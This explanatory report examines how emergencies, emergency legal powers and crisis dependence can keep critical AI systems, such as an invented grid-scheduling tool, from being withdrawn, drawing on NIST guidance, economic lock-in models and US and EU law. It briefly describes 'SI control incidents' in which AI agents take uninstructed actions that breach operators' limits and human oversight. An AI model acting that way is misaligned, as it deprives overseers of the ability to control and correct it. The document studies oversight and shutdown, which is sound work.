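# Emergency Powers and Crisis Dependence as Barriers to Decommissioning Critical AI

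## What it means to withdraw a critical AI system, and what counts as an emergency

A critical AI system is one whose sudden loss would seriously disrupt defence, health care, energy, finance or another essential service. Organisations that adopt one commonly promise that they can withdraw it if it proves unsafe or the public stops wanting it. An emergency such as a war, an epidemic or a natural disaster can make that promise harder to keep, because that is when people depend on the system most. The law may also give officials unusual powers during an emergency, which they can use to stop the system or to keep it running.

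Power grids are one example. The electricity supplied to a grid must match what customers use at every moment, so someone must decide, hour by hour, which power stations run and how hard. According to ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a white paper from the operator of most of the Texas grid, machine learning can give control-room staff real-time recommendations when conditions change quickly. Utility Dive, a trade news site, reported in September 2026 that New York's regulators had audited utilities' use of AI and saw a risk in "growing dependency".

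Suppose a grid operator uses an AI tool to draw up each day's schedule and revise it as the weather changes. The tool runs on a model that an outside company hosts on its own computers. Engineers approve the schedules, and after a few years they approve nearly all of them unchanged.

### Four ways to take the tool away

The operator can suspend an AI scheduling tool, switching it off for an afternoon or a month with the intention of switching it back on. The June 2026 suspension of Fable 5, a model from the AI company Anthropic, was one example. The operator can also roll back to an earlier version of the tool or to whatever the engineers used before they had it. Or the operator can replace the model or its supplier and still have AI write the schedules. Decommissioning is permanent, and requires the operator to end the contract, cut the data feeds from meters and weather services, settle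 what happens to the stored records, and rewrite the control-room procedures that assume an AI schedule will arrive.

An announcement that an operator has "removed the AI" could describe any of these. The most important distinction is between removing one model and no longer automating the task, and much of the evidence on withdrawals establishes only the removal of a model. Kim (2026), in *When the Model Retires*, studied what programmers did when OpenAI, Anthropic or Google shut down a model that their software called. Kim searched the code-sharing site GitHub for changes that moved software off such models and matched 3,933 of them to completed shutdowns. In about 93 percent of these changes, the programmer just replaced the old model's name with a new one. Among those who named a destination, 8 percent had moved to a different company.

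The matching was rough. Two coders checked a sample by hand and judged only 62 percent of the changes to be real migrations, though the share that switched company was the same among those. The projects are also open-source software, which is very different from control-room systems, and Kim's search may have missed programmers who gave up on AI altogether. So the study cannot show how often people end an automated task, but it suggests that a model's retirement is weak evidence that anyone has ended one.

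The EU AI Act's *Article 3* distinguishes "withdrawal", which means keeping a system in the supply chain from reaching the market, from "recall", which means getting it back from its users, taking it out of service or disabling it. Under those definitions, a European order to withdraw the scheduling tool would stop new sales but leave the copy in the control room running. In everyday English, "withdrawal" covers both, along with the four steps above.

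### Who can withdraw it

Several parties can act against the tool, and each controls something different.

| Who | What they control | What they could do about the grid tool |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier | Access to the model, and often the computers it runs on | Cut off this operator, or retire the model for every customer |
| Operator | Its own contracts, data and staff | Stop using the tool and schedule by another method |
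| Regulator | Legal permission to sell or use the tool | Forbid it, or grant a waiver: official permission to depart from a rule |
| Court | Binding orders on the other parties | Halt the tool's use, or block someone else's order to halt it |
| Head of government | Public bodies and, under some emergency laws, private firms | Tell public bodies to drop the tool, or require that it keep running |

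Suppliers have the most fine-grained controls. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of ways to govern AI models in use, lists four: a supplier can slow a customer's access, suspend that customer, retire one version of a model on a published timetable, or close the whole platform in a catastrophe. Suppliers also choose the timetable for retiring a model. Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model, according to Kim, and OpenAI promises at least six months for its generally available models but may give as little as two weeks for previews.

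All of this assumes that the supplier hosts the model. Some developers instead publish a model's weights, the numbers produced by training, so that anyone can run the model on their own machines. The *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) warns that these developers cannot in effect decommission what others build with those weights, and that the same is true after a leak. If the grid operator had downloaded its model, the supplier could not shut it down, but the owner of the computers running it could, whether that was the operator itself or a cloud company.

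Usually only the operator can replace the tool. If a regulator bans it at noon, only the operator's engineers can produce the one o'clock schedule without it. Full shutdown authority therefore requires both the legal right to order a stop and the practical ability to carry it out, and different people often hold these. Governments face the same division when they are the customer, as the United States was when it began removing Anthropic's model Claude from its military in 2026.

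### An orderly withdrawal, step by step

Official American guidance on all this is voluntary. It appears in the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) and a companion playbook, both from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency. NIST is now revising the framework.

Under Govern 1.7, NIST asks organisations to have procedures for phasing out AI systems safely. NIST's *Govern*, a chapter of the playbook, cautions against indiscriminate deletion, since an investigator or regulator may later need the system or its records. It also lists matters a decommissioning policy should cover, including business continuity, links to other systems, data retention and the move to any replacement. On shutdown authority, it asks organisations whether the people who handle a complaint about an AI system have "authority to modify, limit,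 or stop the use of the AI".

Section 2.4 of NIST's *Manage* covers systems that do not perform as intended. It recommends that organisations decide in advance who may bypass, disengage or deactivate such a system, and at what threshold. The grounds for doing so include a system reaching the end of its life, risks above the organisation's tolerance, fixes that are beyond the organisation's capacity or fall short of the legal standard, and an approaching danger that nobody can fix in time. These actions may apply to a single model, a component or the whole system, and may be temporary or permanent. An organisation could therefore follow the provision without ever decommissioning anything.

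An orderly withdrawal starts with an inventory. NIST recommends keeping a database of an organisation's AI systems, with their documentation, code, incident plans and responsible staff. For the scheduling tool, the operator would also want a list of everything that feeds it and everything that uses its output, such as maintenance planning or payments to generators. Such links are easy to lose track of, even in small programs. Kim found that 94 percent of migrations involved editing the source code because programmers had written the model's name directly into it, and 26 percent involved changing the name in three or more files.

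The fallback is the staff, procedures or second system that can do the work once the tool is off. NIST asks organisations to consider workable alternatives that do not use AI, and to plan for redundant or backup systems. On the grid, this might mean older scheduling software and enough engineers on each shift who still know how to use it. The state of the fallback largely determines the switching cost, which is everything the operator spends or loses in moving off the tool, including losses from disruption.

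The next step is to remove the tool in stages. The operator might run the old method alongside it for some weeks, switch a quiet region or the night hours first, and keep the option of reverting until the new arrangement has worked through a cold spell. An emergency may not leave time for this. Kim's figures suggest how much time matters. For Anthropic's models, with 60 to 114 days' notice, 89 percent of migrations came after the shutdown date, compared with 13 percent for an OpenAI service with a year's notice. The comparison is imperfect because leaving the OpenAI service meant rewriting code rather than changing a model name, which may have pushed people to plan ahead.

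The last step, verification, is easy to skip because a withdrawn system can seem to be working. In 14 of the 180 genuine migrations in Kim's hand-checked sample, software had masked the loss of its model. One program for identifying dog breeds kept running but always answered "Golden Retriever". A scheduling tool that failed the same way might keep issuing yesterday's schedule after the weather had changed significantly.

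Verifying that an AI system has been withdrawn also requires checking the organisation that used it. Frimpong (2026), in *AI Debris*, argues that withdrawn systems leave residues in records, routines and skills. The paper proposes that auditors ask whether staff could do the task competently today without the system, whether current records still contain its classifications, and whether the workflow still assumes that its output exists. Frimpong's best-documented case is the algorithm that the Dutch tax authority used from 2013 to 2019 to flag possible childcare-benefit fraud. About 26,000 families faced wrongful accusations, and government reports in 2021 indicated that fewer than half of the recognised victims had received redress. The evidence on lost skills is thinner. Frimpong's second case is a recruiting tool that Amazon abandoned, but Frimpong concedes that no public record shows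 how it affected later hiring. Frimpong also proposes a checklist to accompany the questions, but doubts that organisations will document their own failures unless a regulator or a large customer makes them.

Neither Govern 1.7 nor Manage 2.4 mentions a declared emergency. NIST has started work on guidance specifically for critical infrastructure, and *Concept Note* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026) sets out what it should cover. Sheh and Stanley want AI systems that fail safely, or that lose performance gradually and openly while alerting human supervisors. Those qualities would help an operator get through the first hour without the tool. The note does not mention decommissioning.

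### Two kinds of emergency

An outside emergency, such as a war, an epidemic or an ice storm, increases the need for what the AI system does. A system-caused emergency starts with the system itself, as when the scheduling tool orders power stations off the grid for no good reason.

In October 2026, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), joint guidance from the US standards agency NIST and the security agencies NSA and CISA, defined the "SI control incident". SI stands for "super intelligence", a term that an executive order of 29 September 2026 directed NIST to use, according to a notice on the agency's *Information Technology Laboratory (ITL) SI Program* page. In a control incident, AI agents (systems that act on their own towards a goal) do something significant that nobody instructed, and in doing so breach the limits or human oversight that their operator has set.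 The AI system is the source of the trouble, whereas in a cybersecurity incident a system or its information is the target. If a hacker tricked an AI agent into shutting down power stations, the agencies would not class that as a control incident, because an adversary had given the instruction.

A malfunction also counts as system-caused, even when no agent has overstepped its limits. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin on a meeting of more than 400 participants, gives a wider list that includes attacks on AI systems, misuse, malfunction and unintended actions. Under the EU AI Act, a malfunction is a "serious incident" if it leads to any of several harms, including a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.

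The two kinds of emergency can justify opposite decisions. In an ice storm, the engineers may keep a tool they had planned to remove, because a badly handled changeover could black out a city. If the tool itself threatens to cause the blackout, the emergency is a reason to switch it off. Both can happen at once. A storm unlike anything in the tool's training data could spoil its schedules when the engineers have the least time to write their own. The tool may also have been getting less accurate before the storm. CISA and the Australian Signals Directorate's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* warns that models of industrial processes can drift over time, and an outside emergency is a bad time to discover this.

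A formal declaration of emergency is separate from urgency, which means having little time to act. Officials declare an emergency under a particular law, and the declaration often gives them emergency powers, which are legal powers they may use only in a crisis. Engineers with ten minutes to prevent a blackout can suspend the tool under the operator's ordinary authority, even if no one has declared an emergency. A declaration can also stay in force after the danger has passed, and a waiver that depends on it may keep a forbidden tool in use for just as long.

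### The question

An emergency could make people less likely to withdraw a critical AI system in at least two ways. Officials might use emergency powers or waivers to keep a system that ordinary rules would stop. Crisis dependence, the reliance that forms or deepens during a crisis, could also make the system harder to remove later. This could happen without any official approving it. For example, a grid operator might pause training engineers in manual scheduling during a hard winter and never resume it. An emergency can also hasten withdrawal, by exposing a fault or by giving someone the power to act on one.

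An operator that waits two weeks for a storm to pass and then removes the tool has still kept its promise, and has probably avoided a power cut. The promise fails if the operator never returns to the decision afterwards, or returns to it and finds that nobody can write a schedule by hand any more.

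## Theory: why a crisis could make a system harder to withdraw

The best-known theory of why crisis measures outlast the crisis is the ratchet effect, in which government expands during an emergency and only partly shrinks afterwards. Higgs, an economist who favours smaller government, describes this effect in *The Political Economy of Crisis Opportunism* (2009) and divides each episode into five phases: normal times, expansion, maturity, retrenchment and a new normality.

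In normal times, organised opponents block or weaken most large proposals. A crisis frightens the public into demanding action, but few people have a definite idea of what officials should do, so anyone with a plan ready has the advantage. By Higgs's account, the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 consisted mostly of provisions that the Department of Justice had long wanted. In the maturity phase, the people who won new programmes defend them, enlarge their budgets and try to entrench them, while the public gets used to them. Retrenchment begins when the danger fades and people expect a return to normal.

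Whether a measure survives retrenchment depends largely on who would lose from its removal. Higgs describes "iron triangles" of the legislative committees that fund a programme, the agency that runs it and the businesses that profit from it. People fight harder to keep a benefit than to win it, and each member of the wider public bears too small a share of the cost to have much reason to fight back. Defenders can also find the programme a new purpose. The US War Finance Corporation steered money to essential industries during the First World War, and its managers turned to financing exports once the war ended. President Nixon created a Federal Energy Office to deal with the energy crisis of 1973, and by 1977 it had become the Department of Energy.

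Something similar could happen to an AI scheduling tool that a grid operator brings in during a winter of ice storms. The supplier earns fees, the department that runs the tool gains staff, and the officials who approved it in a hurry may not want to reopen the decision. In spring they might propose using the tool to plan maintenance as well, and might sincerely believe in the idea. The cost of any bad schedules is spread across millions of customers, a few cents at a time.

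Higgs counts government growth as a ratchet only if government ends up larger than it would have been at its pre-crisis rate of growth. Organisations are also adopting AI quickly outside crises, so an operator that uses more AI after a crisis than before it has not necessarily gone through a ratchet. The theory also assumes that the public looks to government first in an emergency, and it is unclear what the equivalent would be for software.

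### Costs that grow with use

A technical system can outlast a crisis even when nobody particularly wants it, because the cost of switching has risen. Economists study this as path dependence, in which early and sometimes accidental choices limit later ones. The classic case is the QWERTY keyboard. Paul David argued in 1985 that the layout survived because typists' skills had to match the machines, it became cheaper to use as more people adopted it, and retraining was expensive.

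In W. Brian Arthur's 1989 model, two technologies compete, each becomes more useful as more people adopt it, and adopters with different tastes arrive in random order. If one technology by chance gets far enough ahead, even people who would otherwise have preferred its rival choose the leader, and the rival gains no new users from then on. The winner may be the one that would have served people worse in the long run.

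A crisis could give a system the early lead. If several grid operators turn to one scheduling tool in the same winter, other software companies will build products around it and new engineers will learn on it. But users would not necessarily be locked in to one model. Most of the programmers in Kim's study switched from one model to another, so users may depend more on having the task automated than on any particular supplier.

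Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis challenged David's example in 1990, arguing that the evidence for a better rival keyboard was weak. If they are right, QWERTY lasted because it worked well enough, and the same might be true of an AI tool that stays in use after a storm.

David Collingridge described a related problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). People can easily change a new technology, but they do not yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, they have built so much around it that changing it is slow and expensive. An emergency can worsen this problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma. An operator that would normally run a two-year trial might put a tool into every control room within a fortnight and come to depend on it before learning much about it. But the operator may also learn faster, because a hard winter tests a tool more severely than several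 mild ones. Collingridge advised favouring technologies whose mistakes stay cheap to correct.

### A 30-month example

An invented example shows how these costs could turn a short delay into a permanent one. Suppose an AI system has 30 months of use left, and keeping it causes an expected net loss of 1 unit (say, $1 million) a month compared with the fallback. Removing the system costs 10 units in calm times and 40 in a crisis, when a botched changeover would do far more damage. The crisis, if it comes, lasts 10 months.

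| When the operator decides | Cost of removal | Loss avoided | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start, in calm | 10 | 30 | Remove |
| At the start, in a crisis | 40 | 30 | Keep |
| After the crisis, with the fallback kept ready | 10 | 20 | Remove |
| After the crisis, if dependence has added 1.5 a month | 25 | 20 | Keep |

In the last case, the operator never removes the system. The loss that removal would prevent shrinks each month, while the cost of removal stays at 25.

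The tipping point is easy to find. If each month of crisis adds *g* to the calm-time cost, removal afterwards costs 10 + 10*g* and avoids a loss of 20. It pays only if *g* is below 1. More generally, let *T* be the months of use left at the start, *h* the monthly loss, *C* the calm-time cost of removal and *D* the length of the crisis. Removal after the crisis pays if

*C* + *gD* < *h*(*T* − *D*),

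which puts the tipping point at *g* = (*hT* − *C*)/*D* − *h*. A longer crisis lowers it. A five-month crisis would block removal for good only if dependence grew by more than 3 a month, while in a 15-month crisis a third of a unit a month would be enough. After 20 months, removal no longer gains anything even if dependence has not grown at all, because the system has so little life left.

Each of the operator's choices is sensible at the time, but together they are expensive. Removing the system during a calm period costs 10 in total. Keeping it through the crisis and then removing it costs 20 if the fallback is ready, while keeping it for all 30 months costs 30. A ready fallback therefore saves 10, so it would be worth paying up to 1 a month during the crisis to maintain it. The table leaves out this maintenance cost, which would not be zero.

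The result also depends heavily on the assumption that dependence does not fade. If the extra 15 fell by 2 a month once the crisis ended, removal would become worthwhile after five months. If it fell by only 1.5 a month, removal would at best break even, because the system's remaining life would also be shrinking.

The system's short remaining life also matters. With 60 months of use left at the start, the tipping point would be 4, and dependence growing at 1.5 a month would not prevent removal. This suggests that lock-in should be less of a problem for long-lived infrastructure, at least if managers plan far ahead, since a manager who looks only two years ahead will decide as if the system had two years left.

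The example also assumes that one party bears every cost. Suppose instead that the operator pays for removal but bears only half of the monthly loss, and the public bears the rest. In calm conditions, the operator would still remove the system, because removal would cost it 10 and save it 15. After the crisis, removal would cost it 10 and save it only 10, so it would have no reason to act even if the fallback were fully working.

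Finally, the monthly loss stays at 1 throughout, which fits an outside emergency such as a storm. In an emergency caused by the system, the loss would jump. If the operator would otherwise keep the system for good, removing it at the start of the crisis is the better choice once the loss during those 10 months exceeds 2 a month. If a ready fallback would make the system easy to remove later, the loss has to exceed 3 a month for immediate removal to be better than waiting.

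### Waiting, and promising to act later

In practice, the operator would be uncertain about the monthly loss, which the example treats as known, and that uncertainty can be a good reason to wait. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck's *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994) explains that when a decision is costly to reverse, a firm should often wait even if acting now would be profitable on average, because it may soon learn something that changes which choice is better. The same reasoning applies to leaving a business, so a firm may rationally keep operating at a loss for some time. One consequence is what economists call hysteresis, in which a change in firms' behavior outlasts the temporary shock that caused it.

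In a variation on the example, the loss will be either 2 a month or nothing, with equal chances, and the operator will find out which in three months. Removing the system now costs 10. Waiting costs an average of 3 in losses, plus a one-in-two chance of paying 10 for removal, for an expected total of 8. The operator should therefore wait, even though removing the system now would be much better than keeping it for all 30 months.

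The answer changes if dependence is growing. If the cost of removal rises by 1.5 a month, it would reach 14.5 by the time the operator knew the truth. Waiting would then cost 10.25 on average, so acting at once would be slightly better. Crisis dependence therefore weakens the case for waiting, but an operator would notice this only if it were tracking the cost of removal.

*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), which models how firms decide whether to adopt AI, cites earlier research on when waiting preserves an option. The firm needs a credible right to act later, a limit on its losses and a meaningful decision left to make. An operator that plans to reconsider its AI tool after the storm, but lets its manual schedulers leave in the meantime, fails the first condition. The paper also compares waiting with running a pilot, which costs less than full deployment and teaches the firm something that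 waiting would not. Although the paper is about adopting AI, an operator could also pilot withdrawing it, for example by having engineers schedule one quiet region by hand during the crisis. This would test the fallback and keep the engineers in practice.

Promising a removal date raises a different problem, which Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott analysed in 1977 as time inconsistency. A plan can be the best available when a government announces it but not when the time comes to carry it out. One of their examples is a flood plain where the government does not want anyone to build. It can announce that it will never put up flood defences there, but if people build houses anyway, it will want to protect them, so people who foresee this will build.

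An exit date can fail in the same way, because staff expectations about it can be self-fulfilling. Suppose the operator in the 30-month example promises at the start of the crisis to remove the system when the crisis ends. If the staff believe this, they keep practising the old method, removal costs 10 and the operator keeps its promise. If they expect the date to slip, they stop practising, removal costs 25 and the operator postpones it.

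Lawmakers sometimes try to make such promises binding with a sunset clause, which ends a law or power on a set date unless they renew it. Legal scholars disagree about the value of these clauses. Gersen argues that temporary laws help legislatures experiment and adjust when a risk is new and poorly understood. Kysar (2011) doubts that they tend to give lawmakers better information or more flexibility. AI systems add a further difficulty, because ending a waiver does not bring back the engineers. Officials who reach the date without a working fallback would have to choose between renewing the waiver and risking a blackout.

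### A model of adopting AI that may be hard to remove

Economists have also built formal models of AI adoption in which irreversibility is a central risk. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) models an economy in which every sector starts with an old technology and can switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to be harmful, which Acemoglu and Lensman call a disaster, and each sector using it then has some probability of being unable to switch back. They suggest, for example, that schools might be unable to give up language models even after it became clear that they harmed learning.

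In this model, society should adopt the new technology in a sector only when the immediate gain exceeds the expected loss from being unable to abandon it. That loss is proportional to the product of three numbers: the current estimate of the probability that a disaster will ever happen, the rate at which it would arrive if it were going to happen, and the probability that the sector could not switch back. If the sector were certain to be able to switch back, the expected loss would be zero, because it could leave the technology at once and suffer no lasting damage. Society should then adopt the technology as soon as it is more productive than the old one.

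The effect is large when half of the sectors cannot switch back. Acemoglu and Lensman consider a case with a 20 percent initial chance that a disaster is coming, an average wait of 20 years if it is, and damages of one to five times a sector's output. Full adoption should then take about 40 years if the new technology improves by 2.6 percent a year, and almost 60 years if it improves by 3.8 percent. Faster improvement calls for slower adoption because a more capable technology also does more damage when it goes wrong. The version they published in 2024 limits this result about faster improvement to cases where the social damages are large and proportional to the technology's productivity.

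In the model, private firms adopt the technology too early because they count only the damages that fall on them. The tax that would correct this is higher in sectors that are more likely to become unable to stop using it.

These figures illustrate the logic and are not forecasts, and Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge huge uncertainty about the values they chose. The model also leaves out factors that are important for withdrawal in a crisis. It fixes in advance each sector's probability of getting stuck, regardless of how long the sector has used the technology or whether it has kept the old method in working order. The only emergencies in the model are those the technology itself causes, so a storm or war cannot raise that probability.

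### Posner and Vermeule's objections

The strongest criticism of the ratchet theory comes from *Accommodating Emergencies* (Posner and Vermeule, 2003), which defends the tendency of American judges to defer to the executive in an emergency. Critics of that deference argue that each emergency leaves the executive with more power than before, a claim closely related to Higgs's.

Posner and Vermeule object that the theory lacks a mechanism that would let powers grow but keep them from shrinking. A later legislature can repeal a power granted in a crisis, so the theory has to explain why it would not. They also find it implausible that rational people would agree to temporary powers that reliably became permanent, since voters and legislators could foresee this and refuse.

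Posner and Vermeule also doubt the historical evidence for the ratchet. Executive power has grown over the long run, but they think technological and demographic change is a more plausible cause than a series of emergencies. They add that believers in the ratchet overlook possible opposing trends, such as the rise of individual rights.

Their remaining objection is that a ratchet might not be bad, because the earlier state of affairs it puts out of reach sometimes deserved to go. *Emergencies and Political Change* (Posner and Vermeule, 2004) credits the American Civil War with the emancipation of the slaves and the Great Depression with social security and labour regulation. Its other example is the Second World War, when governments encouraged women to take jobs in crucial industries, with massive consequences for relations between the sexes afterwards. These examples show that an emergency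 can break up an unjust status quo. They do not support the article's broader suggestion that emergency policies are often better than those of normal times, since Posner and Vermeule do not try to count the bad ones.

Higgs offers the iron triangle as the mechanism that keeps a programme in place after a crisis. But Higgs also holds that organised opponents can block most proposals in normal times, which raises the question of why they cannot remove a programme once normal times return. The answer must be that people defend what they have more fiercely than others attack it. This is plausible, though Higgs supports it with selected episodes.

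*Delegation Running Ratchet*, an essay in the *Texas Law Review*, examines a more concrete mechanism in American law, which Justice Neil Gorsuch called a "retrieval problem" at a Supreme Court hearing in November 2025. Congress can give the president a power by a bare majority, but the president can veto any bill to take it back, and overriding a veto requires a supermajority. A president can likewise veto a resolution to end a national emergency that the same president declared. Congress can largely avoid this problem by drafting laws so that the powers they grant expire automatically. One trade law, for example, lets the president impose a temporary import surcharge for up to 150 days, after which the surcharge ends unless Congress extends it.

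### Do the objections apply to a machine?

The objection about mechanism is much weaker against an AI system than against a legal power. A legislature that repeals an emergency law can restore the old rules the same day, but a grid operator that cancels its contract for an AI tool does not get back its trained schedulers or its old software. Switching costs can keep the tool in place without any iron triangle or veto. The remaining objection is that these costs may be too small to matter, since operators can retrain people and rebuild procedures. The argument for lock-in therefore requires showing that the costs rise quickly enough in a crisis, and fall slowly enough afterwards, to change the decision on whether to withdraw the tool. Evidence on whether staff lose their skills is relevant here.

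The point about consent applies only in part, since crisis dependence can form without anyone agreeing to it. But a rational operator would foresee this and pay to keep the fallback ready if the price was reasonable. The claim that operators will neglect the fallback therefore needs an explanation. One possible explanation is the gap that Acemoglu and Lensman describe between the damage a firm suffers and the damage it causes.

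Technological change is an even better rival explanation for AI than for executive power. AI tools have been improving quickly, so an operator may still have one a year after the storm simply because it is now better than the alternative. One could test this by comparing operators that went through the storm with similar ones that did not.

The question of whether the earlier state was better also applies here, because manual scheduling may have been worse all along. The 30-month example assumes that the fallback is better by 1 a month, which an operator would rarely know. Vermeule (2008) describes a rational legislature as one that updates its view of a risk as the evidence warrants and delegates power accordingly. By the same standard, an operator that keeps a tool because it performed well in a storm has learned from experience.

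Posner and Vermeule borrow a distinction from the legal scholar Mark Tushnet. An emergency can give decision-makers new information about a policy, or it can change the constraints on them. An operator might keep its AI tool because the storm revealed how good it was, which is new information. But if it keeps the tool because nobody can do the work any other way, it is acting under a constraint, and the promise to withdraw the tool has failed. One could test for this by asking whether the operator would adopt the tool today if its old staff and procedures were still in place, which it would not in the 30-month example.

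In both cases, an outside observer would see a tool still running long after the emergency. Theory can identify the conditions under which this amounts to lock-in, but not how often they hold. To find that out, an operator would have to measure how hard the tool is to remove both before and after the crisis.

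## Legal texts: who may stop an AI system, or keep it running, in an emergency

An AI system can stay in use after a crisis because removing it has become too expensive, or because an official has forbidden its removal or exempted it from a rule that would have ended its use. Some laws give officials these powers only in an emergency, while others apply all the time but matter most during emergencies.

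### The American ban on suppliers' off switches

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum on AI for the US armed forces, the intelligence agencies and other bodies with a national security role. *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026) directs them to ensure that no company or adversary can "prevent use of, disable or degrade, or materially modify" an AI system that personnel depend on for their missions, unless the government knows and approves. The memorandum followed a dispute in which Anthropic refused to drop two limits on military use of its model, as Nguyen and Horowitz recount in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*.

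This ban applies to a system because people depend on it, whether or not anyone has declared an emergency. A tool that a unit tries out in peacetime could therefore fall outside the ban, then come under it once the unit relies on it in a war.

The ban covers having the capability to disable a system as well as actually disabling it. A supplier that hosts a model on its own computers has that capability, even if it has promised not to use it. Read literally, the memorandum would therefore require agencies to run such models on machines the agencies control. But it also allows agencies to comply "through contractual clauses", which suggests that a supplier's promise may be enough.

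Trump's memo instructs agencies and does not bind companies directly. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law specialist, made this point in Breaking Defense's *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle*. She said the government would have to implement the policy company by company and contract by contract, and she was waiting to see the clauses. The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting 'most advanced AI' into military hands* went further than the memo's text when it concluded that a company could no longer pull a deployed model from military use on its own.

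The government can still stop a system itself. Under the memorandum, military AI must be controllable, meaning that someone can monitor it and take corrective action. But the memorandum sets no threshold for a shutdown and names no official who can order one. It also gives no deadline for answering a supplier that asks to switch off a faulty model. The public text defines "AI incident response" but never uses the term. A classified annex was due within 90 days.

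### Dropping a supplier, and the exceptions

NSPM-11 also directs agencies to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that have repeatedly acted against the memorandum's policies. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), interprets this as aimed at companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. The memorandum does not mention such limits, though a model's refusal to do certain tasks might count as preventing use.

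The head of an agency can grant an exception when working with such a company is necessary for national security, for example because of "operational imperatives". An exception can last up to a year, and the agency head must report it in writing to two presidential advisers within 30 days. Neither Congress nor a court has to approve it, and the memorandum does not say whether the agency can renew it. Breaking Defense noted that the provision could allow the National Security Agency to keep using Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model.

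The memorandum gave agencies 120 days to revise their purchasing rules so that they could quickly bring in advanced models from several suppliers and depend less on any one company. The White House's *Fact Sheet* reported that the Pentagon had already signed agreements with eight AI companies in May 2026 to use their products on classified networks. Having several suppliers should make it easier to replace a model, but it helps much less with decommissioning, because the public text does not require agencies to keep staff or procedures that can do the work without AI.

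### What has followed the memorandum

NSPM-11 replaced National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25), which President Biden issued in October 2024, and its associated guidance. A framework published with NSM-25 had prohibited some uses of AI, identified high-impact uses that needed extra scrutiny and set minimum risk management practices. The digital rights group EPIC objected in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that NSPM-11 contains no such framework. NSPM-11 does order a new governance policy, which was due by 3 September 2026.

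A revision of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons was due the same day. It was still pending on 24 July, when Tan (2026) discussed it in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, and the latest public version appears to be the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). US policy does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons (Congressional Research Service, *Defense Primer*, 2026), but the 2023 directive requires that people be able to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. It also allows the deputy secretary of defense to waive the senior-level review of a new autonomous weapon in cases of urgent military need, though not the legal review.

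The short deadline worried some people. US Senator Gallego (2026) asked in a letter how the new directive would prevent friendly fire and warned that adversaries might manipulate hastily fielded systems. Jack Shanahan, who founded the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, told Breaking Defense that three months was enough for modest changes but that a sweeping overhaul would be hard to do properly that quickly. The memorandum also calls for annual reviews, which CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* describes as the directive's first fixed revision cycle. Officials could use these reviews to tighten the safeguards or, during a war, to loosen them.

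### Should a supplier have a switch?

The government's case is that a commander who has planned an operation around an AI system cannot have a company switch the system off halfway through. The White House wants a supply chain "that cannot be severed in times of conflict", and in its fact sheet it blames the earlier policy for dependence on single suppliers that "left our warfighters exposed". There is also a democratic argument for government control, since voters can remove a president but have no say over who runs an AI company.

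Nguyen, formerly the National Security Agency's chief responsible AI officer, is sympathetic to much of this. In Nguyen and Horowitz's assessment, Nguyen describes the United States as a large customer for a technology that it did not design and cannot easily give up. But Nguyen thinks the memorandum settles only who controls a deployed system, and leaves open whether the supplier, the president, the courts or Congress should decide what the system may be used for. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had already ordered in January 2026 that suppliers accept "any lawful use" of their models, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. Nguyen wants Congress to set the limits, and a Senate committee has approved provisions on the subject.

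Horowitz, who worked on the Biden-era policies, sees more continuity than change in the memorandum and has more doubts about how it will be implemented than about its wording. Holding commanders accountable protects people only if the officials who enforce that accountability respect outside checks, and Horowitz questions whether this White House does.

The argument for the ban is strongest when the emergency comes from outside the system, such as a war in which the system works as intended, and much weaker when the system itself is the danger. A supplier sees how its model behaves for many customers, so it may discover a serious fault before the military does, but under the ban it would need approval before acting. This requirement would do little harm if approval came quickly, but the officials deciding would be the people who least wanted to lose the system, and they might be in the middle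 of a battle.

### Rules that suspend safeguards

Civilian agencies in the United States follow a separate rule, memorandum M-25-21, which the Office of Management and Budget, the White House's budget office, issued in April 2025. NSPM-11 still cited it as guidance in June 2026. The memorandum covers "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions or actions that seriously affect people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such systems before using them, monitor them and ensure that people can oversee them. They must stop using any system that does not meet these minimum practices.

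An agency's chief AI officer can waive a practice in writing on the ground that following it would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations. The agency must track its waivers, reassess them each year and report them to the budget office, but waivers have no fixed end date.

The critical-operations ground for a waiver becomes easier to meet as an agency grows more dependent on its AI system. Suppose the Bonneville Power Administration, the federal agency that runs much of the high-voltage grid in the Pacific Northwest, adopted an AI scheduling tool without the required testing and then let its manual schedulers leave. An official could truthfully write that stopping the tool to test it would impede critical operations, even though the agency created that problem by neglecting its fallback. Under NSPM-11, reliance on a system also brings it within the ban on suppliers'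 switches.

European law has a narrower exception. The EU AI Act requires "high-risk" systems, which include some used in electricity supply, to pass a conformity assessment before entering service. Under Article 46, reproduced in RGPD's *Derogation from conformity assessment procedure*, a national market surveillance authority can allow a particular system into use before the assessment is finished, but only for exceptional reasons of public security, the protection of life and health, environmental protection, or the protection of key industrial and infrastructural assets. The permission lasts for a limited period during the assessment, which must finish "without undue delay".

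In an urgent case, police and civil protection authorities can start using a system without permission and request it during or after use. If permission is refused, they must stop at once and discard the system's outputs.

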